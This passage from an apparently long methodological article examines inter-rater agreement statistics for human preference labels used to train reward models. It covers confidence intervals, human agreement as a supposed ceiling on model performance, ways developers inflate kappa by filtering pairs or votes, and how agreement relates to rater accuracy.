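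### How precise is the estimate?

A kappa computed from a sample of pairs will differ somewhat from the kappa of the population. Fleiss's 1971 paper gave formulas for the standard error, but they were wrong. Fleiss, Nee and Landis replaced them in *Large sample variance of kappa* (1979).

The replacement formulas assume that the raters agree only by chance, so you can use them to test whether kappa is 0 but not to put an interval around a kappa of 0.6. Gwet found that researchers had used them for such intervals for decades, with help from packages such as SPSS. In a simulation with seven raters and a true kappa of 0.56, the formulas' 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time. Intervals from Gwet's own variance formula, which doesn't assume that raters agree only by chance, contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

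For forced choices that divide evenly, Gwet's formula becomes very simple. Each pair has its own value, $2P_i - 1$, where $P_i$ is the agreement on that pair, and kappa is the average of these values. Its standard error is just the standard error of an average:

$$SE = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } (2P_i - 1)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With three raters, a unanimous pair has a value of 1 and a split pair −1/3. For the ten pairs in the earlier example, these values give a standard error of 0.20 and an approximate 95% interval from 0.20 to 1.00. For the 5,651 pairs of research reports, the standard error is about 0.009, which gives an interval almost identical to the published one of 0.412 to 0.444.

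The interval for that dataset comes from bootstrapping, which needs no variance formula. You draw pairs at random from the dataset, each with all its votes, and put each one back after drawing it, until you have drawn as many as the dataset contains. You calculate kappa for this new sample, then repeat the process a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting kappas.

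Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared bootstrap confidence intervals with intervals based on the 1979 formula in 81 simulated settings of 50 to 200 items each. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the formula's intervals usually contained it much less often. Fleiss' kappa also normally requires dropping every item with a missing vote. When half the votes were missing in the simulations, its estimates were off by more than 20%, while Krippendorff's alpha stayed accurate.

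Kappa's confidence interval can be wide even when agreement is high. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people gave each test question one of two labels. For one language, they were unanimous on 84% of the questions, yet kappa was 0.25 and its interval included 0. These figures imply that the rarer label made up only about 8% of the votes, so the estimate depended on a few questions, and a resample could easily leave some of them out.

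In a large dataset, almost any kappa will be statistically significant. With 5,651 pairs and three raters each, a kappa of 0.02 would differ significantly from 0, though two raters would agree on only 51% of pairs. Zapf and colleagues point out that kappa can be shown to exceed 0.6 only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.6. James also recommends reporting intervals, along with the patterns of disagreement.

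The interval from 0.412 to 0.444 comes from resampling pairs, so it shows only how kappa might vary if the same sixteen experts judged more pairs of the same kind. Another sixteen experts could have a kappa well outside it. Resampling single pairs also treats them as independent, which pairs from the same task may not be. *ReFigBench* (2026), which compares AI systems that redraw scientific figures as editable slides, resampled whole tasks instead of single comparisons.

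### Does human agreement limit how well a model can do?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a model could reach. On this view, if experts agree with each other on 71% of pairs, no model could predict their choices more often than that. Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of this belief for their 2017 paper, *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They found many papers that stated it, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service found any that established it. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored higher than the agreement between annotators. This suggests that agreement is not an upper limit, but some of the comparisons may be unfair because the systems' scores and the agreement figures often came from different measures.

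A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 80% of raters would choose A in a certain pair. Two random raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always chooses A agrees with a random rater 80% of the time, and with the majority of three raters about 90% of the time. The model does better because it never gives the minority answer, which each rater sometimes does.

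*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same effect in simulations. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a feature of each item. A model trained on 1,000 of these labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model could lose this advantage when the annotators used information it didn't have. Agreement between people therefore doesn't limit how well a model can score, though it is a rough guide to how hard a task is, and low agreement often goes with low model scores.

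*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* nevertheless calls the experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their labels. The developers' best model chose the same report as the majority of experts in 65.68% of test pairs. They conclude that it closed most of the gap to the experts, and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limitations.

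The two percentages measure different things. The 71.4% is how often one expert agrees with another, and the 65.68% is how often the model agrees with a majority label. To compare them, you need to know how often the best possible model would match the majority. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, and that each expert independently finds it with probability $q$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

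$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.714$$

The solution is $q$ = 0.83, which means that each expert is right about 83% of the time. A model that always gave the correct answer would match the majority label whenever at least two of the three experts were right. The probability of that is

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.92$$

The limit would then be 92%, which leaves a lot of room above 65.68%.

The answer changes if many pairs are contested. Suppose experts are unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 57.2%. Two experts still agree 71.4% of the time, because they match by chance on half of the contested pairs. The best possible model always matches the majority on the unanimous pairs, but only half the time on the contested ones, where chance decides the majority. Its score is 42.8% + 28.6% = 71.4%.

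The best possible score is 71.4% only in this extreme case. For any other mixture of pairs with the same agreement, it is higher, up to 92%.

Guessing would score 50%, so the developers' model has covered 73% of the distance from guessing to the best possible score if the limit is 71.4%, but only 37% if the limit is 92%. The model's own score is uncertain by about four points either way, because the test set is only about a tenth of the data. The developers may be right that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, but they can't establish this from three votes per pair. Collecting five votes per pair on a sample would tell them more. If opinion on every pair is split 83–17, about 20% of the sampled pairs should get a 3–2 vote, compared with about 36% if the pairs are a mixture of unanimous and evenly divided ones.

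*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes per pair. The votes split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. *TASTE* proposes two limits, one of which is 74.1%, described as the accuracy of a single rater against the majority of the other four. But the vote counts give 74.1% only if the majority includes the rater's own vote. Accuracy against the other four alone is about 60%, counting ties as half a match.

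The other proposed limit, 76.7%, assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 pairs. This underestimates how well a model can do on the close votes. If 70% of designers prefer a design, 70% of the 3–2 votes will also go its way, so a model that knows which design is more popular will predict them better than chance. If every pair split 70–30, you would expect 17% of votes to be 5–0, 39% 4–1 and 44% 3–2, which is close to the actual counts. The best possible model would then match the majority on 84% of pairs. The developers treat any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of an error, such as test answers leaking into the training data, but a good model could score that high legitimately.

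A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. In *ReFigBench*, an AI judge matched 72.4% of decisive human choices, while people matched each other on 59.1% of the pairs that more than one person had labelled. However, people could also declare a tie, and about 30% of their judgments were not decisive. The 59.1% appears to include those judgments, while the 72.4% excludes them.

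The comparison is often unfair because the AI is scored against the majority label, which is less noisy than one person's choice. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. An AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed only 56.0% of the time. This 16-point gap exaggerates the difference. A fairer comparison is the average share of people who sided with the majority, 65.2%. That figure slightly favors the people, because each person's vote helps decide the majority, so the AI judge probably did predict the majority better than a typical person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures the effect of using majority labels directly. Replacing single human coders' labels with the majority of three raised agreement between the AI models and the human labels by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's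 alpha, even though the AI labels stayed the same.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each person, like the AI model, with the median of other people's ratings. The study used rating scales and tested AI models as judges of software tasks. In one task, six people rated how well a programmer's note explained the reason for a change to some code. On the notes that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while agreement between the human raters was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

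Selecting the items that people disagree about also puts people at a disadvantage, because those items are chosen for low human agreement. He and colleagues tested this on summaries of code by having one human rater stand in for the AI judge and using the other two raters' disagreements to decide which summaries were contested. On those summaries, the stand-in also appeared to beat the human raters, by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had. Over all the items, the best AI judge from each of the three original studies scored below the matched human baseline, although for one task, rating code readability, the difference was not statistically significant.

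## What values are reported, and what can raise them?

Researchers often describe kappa using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Many papers on preference data quote these words as evidence that the labels are good enough to use. But a developer can often raise kappa to the next category without the raters judging any better, for instance by choosing easier pairs or discarding votes that disagree.

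### Grades and cut-offs

In the full scale, as listed in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), a kappa up to 0.20 means "none to slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Content analysis, the field for which Scott devised his index, has a stricter convention, which Carletta passed on to language researchers. As *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons* describes it, a kappa above 0.8 indicates good replicability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions.

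If three raters make forced choices that divide evenly between A and B overall, a Fleiss' kappa of $\kappa$ means that all three agree on $(3\kappa+1)/4$ of the pairs.

| Kappa | Place on the two scales | Two raters agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Top of "slight" | 60% | 40% |
| 0.40 | Top of "fair" | 70% | 55% |
| 0.60 | Top of "moderate" | 80% | 70% |
| 0.67 | "Substantial"; lowest value for tentative conclusions | 84% | 75% |
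| 0.80 | Top of "substantial"; threshold for good replicability | 90% | 85% |

Neither convention has a mathematical basis. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Hoek and Scholman, in *Evaluating discourse annotation*, note that Landis and Koch's scale was meant for medicine and that none of the usual guidelines has a theoretical basis. The two conventions also conflict, since a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under the other convention. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) gives a lower range, 0.4 to 0.6, as the usual threshold for sufficient agreement. It cites Landis and Koch, who named grades but set no threshold.

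A fixed cut-off also ignores how the developer will use the labels. Artstein and Poesio say that the agreement required depends on the purposes of the study. If kappa for single votes is 0.60, the average of three votes has a reliability of 0.82, so votes that miss a 0.8 cut-off individually can pass it when averaged. The grade also depends on the coefficient. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* applies the same grades to Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, but on heavily skewed labels the same votes can be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. James cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from replication, which means collecting the labels again and comparing the results.

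### Values from recent datasets

Early RLHF projects published little about chance-corrected agreement. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which would mean a kappa of at most 0.46 if they had to pick one of two responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists Anthropic's 2022 helpful-harmless dataset as having one rater per prompt, so nobody can calculate kappa from it. For MT-Bench in 2023, human raters agreed with each other on 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% without them.

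Recent projects report kappa more often, and for very different comparisons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked people which of two AI agent responses handled private information better. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared dialogues about dementia care, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared answers from six AI models. Other projects compared images or videos. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) paired an image that matched a description with a more stereotypical one that didn't. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had experts compare Chinese paintings, and *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had professional annotators judge AI-generated videos.

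| Source | Pairs | Raters per pair | Options | Agreement | Before or after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | 40,476 | 3–5, of whom three count | Six grades, no tie | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.890 | After |
| *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* | 900 | Several | A, B or tie | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.681 | Unclear |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | Win, tie or lose, derived from ratings | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 | After calibration and removal of flawed pairs |
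| *PrivacyAlign* | 1,350 | 2.6 on average | Probably includes a tie | Cohen's kappa 0.606 | After |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 | 3 | Three | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 | Before |
| Casu and colleagues | 120 | 5 | A, B or tie, recorded by model | Krippendorff's alpha 0.47 | After removal of one rater |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 5,651 | 3 | Apparently two | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | Unclear |
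| Zhao and colleagues | 1,836 | 5 | A, B or tie | Fleiss' kappa 0.373 | Before |
| *Diverging Preferences* (MultiPref, 2024) | 10,461 | 4 | Graded, with ties | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.268 | Apparently before |

(For *PrivacyAlign*, the probable tie option is an inference. Its raters agreed on 78.1% of comparisons, which on evenly divided two-way choices would give a kappa of only 0.56.)

These datasets can't be ranked by their kappas, because both the subjects and the coefficients differ. Quadratic weighting, which NVIDIA uses for HelpSteer, penalises a mismatch by the square of its distance on the scale. Scores of −1 and 1, where the raters chose opposite responses, therefore get the same penalty as scores of −3 and −1, where they chose the same one. Still, the only value above 0.8 comes from a project that had already removed the votes and pairs with the most disagreement.

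### Easier pairs

Developers can change kappa before anybody votes, by choosing which responses to compare. The Bradley–Terry model shows how large the effect can be. If the better response's score is higher by $d$, the share of raters who prefer the better response is $s = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. When the developer assigns the names A and B by coin toss, a dataset in which every pair has the same gap has a kappa of

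$$\kappa = (2s-1)^2 = \left(\frac{e^d-1}{e^d+1}\right)^2$$

| Quality gap | Raters who prefer the better response | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

Agreement among the same raters, judging in the same way, rises from "fair" on pairs with a gap of 1 to "almost perfect" on pairs with a gap of 3. A dataset with equal numbers of both has a kappa of 0.52, which rises to 0.82 if the developer drops the closer pairs.

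Datasets differ a lot in how easy their comparisons are. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues took responses from 17 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, and always paired responses from two different models, so some of the comparisons were probably easy. Among the image studies in the table, kappa was 0.681 where one image was correct and the other wasn't, and 0.373 where experts compared the artistic merits of paintings. Different raters and a different coefficient also contribute to that gap.

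A developer may even want pairs that divide people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which each rater picks the best of four responses. Three of the four opening responses come from a method that makes a model produce deliberately varied answers, because ordinary responses were too alike to reveal differences in people's values. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If the method works, it should lower agreement, and a low kappa would then be a sign of success. (A kappa for choices among four responses wouldn't be comparable with those in the table anyway, because chance agreement can be as low as 25%.)

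### Dropping pairs and votes

In the earlier example, seven of the ten pairs were unanimous, three were split, and kappa was 0.6. Dropping the three split pairs leaves only unanimous ones and raises kappa to 1.0.

New raters wouldn't agree perfectly on those seven pairs. How much they would agree depends on why the original raters split on the other three. If 89% of people prefer one response in every pair, the seven are no clearer than the three, and new raters would have a kappa of about 0.6 on them, the same as before filtering. If instead everyone agrees on six pairs and people are evenly divided on four, the original raters probably agreed by chance on one of the four, and the filter kept it. New raters would then have a kappa of about 0.86 on the seven. Filtering selects clearer pairs only in the second case, but the calculated kappa of 1.0 is too high in both.

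*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappa at each stage of filtering. Its scale and filter were much like those of HelpSteer3. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores. It rose to 0.843 when the developers kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those still differed by more than two points. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. They call this "strong" agreement and say it suggests "good reliability of our collected data".

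I don't think the last two values can support that conclusion, because the same filter would produce similar values from random votes. If three raters each rolled a die to pick one of the six scores, which run from −3 to 3 without a zero, there would be 216 equally likely combinations. The first step keeps the 60 with a spread of two points or less, and in 54 of those all three scores are on the same side of zero. The other six combine −1s and 1s, so their averages round to zero and the second step removes them, leaving votes that agree perfectly on which response is better. If you measure distances on the scores themselves, weighted kappa is 0 for the raw votes, 0.83 after the first step and 0.86 after the second.

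NVIDIA's raters had a raw kappa of 0.489, so they were clearly not scoring at random. The raw kappa is the relevant figure for how well one rater's score predicts another's.

Extra raters make the filter easier to pass. Any three scores on the same side of zero lie within two points of each other. With five raters, at least three scores must be on the same side, so every pair passes. If the scores are 2, 2, 3, −2 and −3, the filter keeps the first three, and a pair that split the raters three to two enters the dataset as unanimous. With four raters, a pair can fail only if they split evenly.

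Many developers drop close pairs because a reward model learns little from a label that could easily have gone the other way. Some filters are mild. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response and discards only the pairs that come out exactly even. For the remaining pairs, it keeps each response's share of the votes. *ResponseRank* ignores ties in both training and testing, though they make up about 26% of the MultiPref labels it uses.

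*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) filtered by strength of preference. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. "Slightly better" judgements were less consistent, so the developers tested their models only on pairs in which a rater had called one response "much better". This gives the test clearer answers, but it doesn't measure how a model handles close comparisons, which may be most of the comparisons it makes in use.

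Testing whether a filter selects clearer pairs requires votes that the filter didn't use. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports such a test. Three AI judges compared corrections of ungrammatical text, and the developers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded pairs, and they agreed with each other more often on the kept ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of kept pairs and 57.9% of discarded pairs. The samples are small, but the filter can't have raised the people's agreement by removing their dissenting votes, because it used only the AI judges' votes.

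### Removing raters who disagree

Developers also remove raters, often with good reason. Raters who click at random or misunderstand the task usually disagree with everyone else, but so do raters with unusual tastes. If all the raters are careful, but 70% always prefer the shorter response and 30% always prefer the longer one, kappa is 0.16. Removing the 30% raises it to 1.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tests this kind of filter on data where people legitimately differ. One of its methods scores each rater by their average Cohen's kappa with the other raters and removes the lowest scorers. Its main finding, given in the subtitle, is that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels in the data.

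Casu and colleagues removed one of six raters. That rater agreed with the other five on 49% of comparisons, while those five agreed with each other on 56%. These figures imply that the removal raised average agreement only slightly, from about 54% to 56%, and alpha from about 0.44 to 0.47.

Showing raters the same pairs twice can help distinguish carelessness from different taste. A careless rater will often contradict their earlier choice, while a rater with unusual standards should mostly repeat it. Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs a second time, and the experts made the same judgement 78% to 93% of the time. The developers also flagged and reviewed the experts who disagreed most with the consensus, and kept them all. These checks are part of the reason the kappa of 0.373 is more informative than many higher values.

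### Changing how chance is counted

The way Casu and colleagues recorded the votes raised their alpha more than removing a rater did. They labelled each vote with the name of the preferred model, or as a tie. There were six models, but each pair showed answers from only two. Pooling the label shares over the whole dataset makes chance agreement much too low, because it treats all six names as possible choices in every pair.

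Raters who choose between two answers by tossing a coin agree half the time. If the labels are model names and all six models are equally popular, each name gets a sixth of the labels. Chance agreement is then 1/6, and kappa is (1/2 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = 0.40, the top of the "fair" range, even though the choices were random. Casu and colleagues' raters agreed on 56% of comparisons and called 23% of them ties. If the developers had recorded the votes as A, B or tie, with A and B assigned at random, alpha would have been about 0.32.

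Pooling different questions can also raise kappa. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), which used rating scales, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for all its quality dimensions together. It notes that this is higher than the average for the separate dimensions, because differences between the dimensions add to the pooled value. Suppose raters call 90% of answers polite and 10% funny, but pick which ones at random. They agree 82% of the time on each question, exactly as often as chance predicts, so each kappa is 0. When the two questions are pooled, half the labels are "yes" and half are "no", so chance agreement falls to 50%. The raters still agree 82% of the time, so kappa rises to 0.64.

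### Discussion until raters agree

In *Reward Lightning*, developers at Tencent tried to make their kappa reliable by first having five professional annotators independently rate a pilot batch of 200 video pairs. The annotators then discussed their conflicts to "unify their subjective standards", and repeated this process until agreement stabilised. Finally, the developers calculated a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 ± 0.03 on a separate sample of 1,000 pairs.

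The 0.68 was measured on a separate sample, so the annotators could not have reached it by remembering what they had settled on for the pilot pairs. It is therefore good evidence that these five people had learned to apply a common standard to new videos. It is weaker evidence about what other annotators would do, because much of the standard may exist only in the memory of people who took part in the discussions.

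The standard also included a formula. The annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 for motion, match to the prompt, and visual quality. The developers doubled the first two ratings, added the third, and called the pair a tie if the two videos' totals differed by one point or less. Under this rule, a one-point difference in visual quality alone always produces a tie. Two annotators whose ratings differ only by that point can therefore end up with the same label. The developers also discarded pairs with severe flaws, and pairs in which neither video was at least acceptable on all three criteria.

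Discussion inflates kappa most when it comes before the votes are recorded. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 32 people classify research papers on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents. These are not preference labels, but the survey describes the problem clearly. The calculated kappa was 1.00 for fifteen free-text fields, and the survey warns that this reflects "consensus text entry rather than an independent reliability estimate".

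Its kappa of 0.867 for the main classification is based on independent first judgements, but the published data count two coders as agreeing whenever the log contains no disagreement between them. Any difference they settled without logging it therefore counts as agreement. Preference datasets have the same problem if the developer stores only the final label after a discussion, because nobody can then tell how often the raters first disagreed.

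### Sharing an AI assistant

Raters who use the same AI assistant can agree more often without talking to each other, which raises kappa. Suppose two raters working alone would match on 70% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.40 when choices are evenly divided. If each rater instead copies an assistant's choice on an independently chosen random half of the pairs, and the assistant agrees with people 70% of the time, both raters copy it on a quarter of the pairs. They always match on those pairs and still match on 70% of the rest. Overall agreement rises to 77.5% and kappa to 0.55, although the assistant is no better at the task than the raters.

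Raters who copy their answers from an AI model can raise kappa, because AI judges usually repeat their own verdicts. Casu and colleagues asked six models to compare the same pairs twice under identical conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its verdict 81% of the time and DiffusionGemma 97%. If two raters each pasted every pair into DiffusionGemma and copied the result, their kappa would be about 0.94, assuming the two answers won equally often. On a different set of pairs, the six models matched individual people on only 69% to 75% of comparisons where neither the model nor the person declared a tie.

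New raters with the same assistant would reproduce this agreement, so the labels would be reliable in a narrow sense. But the developer would have paid several people for what is largely one model's opinion. Wang and colleagues let HelpSteer3 raters search the internet to check facts but prohibited them from using language-model tools. A high kappa can't show whether raters obeyed such a rule, because widespread cheating would also raise it.

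### When higher agreement does reflect better judgement

Training raters or rewriting their instructions often improves the labels, as most developers who do this would argue. Raters who don't know whether to penalise a correct answer in the wrong language will guess, and their guesses will differ. Adding a line to the instructions that tells them whether to penalise it can fix this.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains in agreement during a project in which people rated single responses. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791. Between the first two measurements, NVIDIA and its contractor clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as unclear prompts. However, they also added raters where the first three disagreed strongly, kept only the three closest ratings, and removed people who consistently disagreed with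 others. The last increase came from dropping about 10% of the samples. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations, so it is impossible to tell how much the clearer guidelines helped. The raw preference scores collected alongside these ratings had a kappa of only 0.489, which suggests to me that much of the increase came from excluding data.

Zhao and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a change in method can raise kappa. The same experts judged the same paintings twice, first rating each from 1 to 5 and later comparing them directly. Fleiss' kappa was 0.306 for the ratings, once converted into wins, ties and losses, and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. Both calculations used the same experts, pairs and labels, so selection can't explain the difference. One plausible cause is that people use a five-point scale differently. Some experts gave extreme scores to 10% of paintings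 and others to 81%. Familiarity may also have helped, because the experts had already seen every painting when they made the comparisons.

A developer could copy the main features of this comparison to check whether kappa rises because raters judge better or only because somebody discards votes or pairs, which wouldn't mean the raters had improved. The developer would draw two sets of pairs at random from the same source, have raters judge one set before training and the other after it, and calculate kappa from every vote. A higher kappa after training would mean that the training had changed how the raters judge, though possibly only by giving them a shared habit.

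A second team can help show whether the first team's agreement comes from a private convention, such as always preferring the shorter answer when in doubt. The second team receives the written instructions but takes no part in the first team's discussions. If the instructions explain how to recognise a better response, the two teams should agree with each other nearly as well as each agrees internally. If the first team has settled on a private convention, its internal kappa will be high and its agreement with the second team lower. Including some pairs with a known correct answer also helps, because training that improves judgement should raise raters' accuracy on those pairs as well as their agreement.

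## Can raters agree and still be wrong?

Raters can agree and still be wrong, and kappa can't rule this out. If we reverse every label in any set of forced choices between Response A and Response B, two raters who matched on a pair still match, and two who differed still differ, so observed agreement stays the same. The overall shares of A and B swap, so chance agreement also stays the same, and kappa doesn't change. But accuracy changes from $a$ to $1-a$, because every correct label becomes wrong and vice versa.

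You can also reverse the votes on only some of the pairs. Agreement on each pair stays the same, and so does kappa, as long as A and B still get about half the votes each. So the majority could be right about every pair, none of them, or any share in between, with the same kappa. To infer accuracy from agreement, you have to assume something about how raters make mistakes.

### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

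Suppose that every pair has one correct answer, and that each rater finds it with probability $a$, whichever pair it is and whatever the other raters choose. Observed agreement is then $a^2+(1-a)^2$, as in the earlier calculation for the research reports. If A is the correct answer in half of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa simplifies to

$$\kappa = 2\left[a^2+(1-a)^2\right]-1 = (2a-1)^2$$

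When kappa is 0.8, $2a-1$ is either 0.89 or −0.89, so the raters are right either 95% of the time or 5% of the time. If you assume they do better than chance, the answer is 95%.

| Kappa | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 72% | 81% |
| 0.40 | 82% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 99% |

If these premises hold, the majority label is right nine times out of ten even at a kappa of 0.40. But some of the premises are much more likely to hold than others.

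The formula's result measures accuracy only if each comparison has a correct answer. If 95% of people would choose the same poem in each of many pairs, kappa is 0.81 and the formula gives an accuracy of 95%, even though neither choice is right or wrong.

The labels also need to be balanced, which developers can mostly ensure by tossing a coin to decide which response is A. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* shows that observed agreement depends only on the raters' accuracy and the number of categories, while kappa also depends on how common each category is.

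The formula is still roughly right when raters aren't equally good. If one rater is right 99% of the time and another 85%, kappa is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%, close to their true average of 92%. The formula is somewhat less accurate when some pairs are harder to judge than others. If raters are right 99% of the time on half of the pairs and 70% on the other half, kappa is 0.56 and the formula gives 87%, but the true figure is 84.5%.

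The premise that raters beat chance can fail on questions with a popular wrong answer, though it usually seems safe. When it fails, adding raters makes the majority label less likely to be right. If each of three independent raters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in an experiment on human labelling, though not of preferences. In the blocks of items with the most lopsided mixes of labels, error rates rose as more people voted, because the average person was usually wrong.

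Agreement is stronger evidence that raters are right when they have many options than when they have two. People often defend agreement by arguing that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, but with two options, two raters who are both wrong always match. Suppose two raters are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. With five options and mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong ones, 90% of their matching votes are correct. With two options, only 69% are.

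You can drop most of these premises and still get a limit on accuracy. For a pair with a correct answer, a randomly chosen rater's accuracy is the share of the rater population that would choose that answer. With balanced labels, kappa is the average of $(2s_i-1)^2$, where $s_i$ is the preference share. That quantity depends on how far the split is from 50–50 and not on which side is correct. It follows that the average accuracy of single labels, $\bar{a}$, must lie in the range

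$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2} \;\le\; \bar{a} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

Single labels therefore can't be more than 72% accurate when kappa is 0.20, but their accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95% when kappa is 0.80. Where a right answer exists, low agreement is good evidence that many single labels are wrong, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

*Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) showed that agreement data can give a direct estimate of accuracy or only an upper bound, depending on the rating process. Uebersax used one statistical model for traits that an item either has or lacks, and another for traits that vary by degree. For example, whether a program runs is the first kind of trait, and how clearly it is written is the second. A preference label may depend on both, so it is often hard to know which model applies.

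### Estimating each rater's errors

Kappa is a single figure for the whole panel. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's errors separately. Like kappa, it doesn't require knowing the correct labels.

The method treats the correct label of each item as unknown and gives every rater their own error rates. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater disagrees with those labels, and uses these error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

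It may seem odd that you can grade raters without knowing any answers. With three raters, balanced labels and independent mistakes, the reason is simple. If $\kappa_{12}$ is the kappa between raters 1 and 2, then $\kappa_{12} = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$, and the same holds for the other two combinations. You can solve these equations for the first rater's accuracy:

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{\kappa_{12}\,\kappa_{13}}{\kappa_{23}}$$

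Suppose rater 1 has a kappa of 0.16 with each of the other two raters, who have a kappa of 0.04 with each other. The right-hand side is then 0.64, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the other two.

These estimates can change the final label. If rater 1 chooses A and the other two choose B, majority rule picks B. But this pattern of votes has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is correct. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, these votes make A 80% likely to be correct. Uebersax also gives formulas for combining raters' opinions more accurately than majority rule does.

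The results depend on the assumed model of how people make mistakes. In a Dawid–Skene model, raters can make an error on any item. In *The Meaning of Kappa*, Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996) considers a model in which some items are clear and always get the same label, and raters guess on the rest. In one example, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies three times each for signs of cancer. Kappa was 0.79, which on a strict reading means that 79% of the biopsies were clear to the pathologist. That reading assumes that the pathologist's guesses were positive as often as the clear judgements were. This assumption fitted the data poorly, and without it the estimate fell to 65%, though with a standard error of 20 points.

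Guggenmoos-Holzmann also points out that you can raise kappa in such a model either by making unclear items clearer or by getting raters to guess the same way, which doesn't improve their judgement.

### When raters share a mistake

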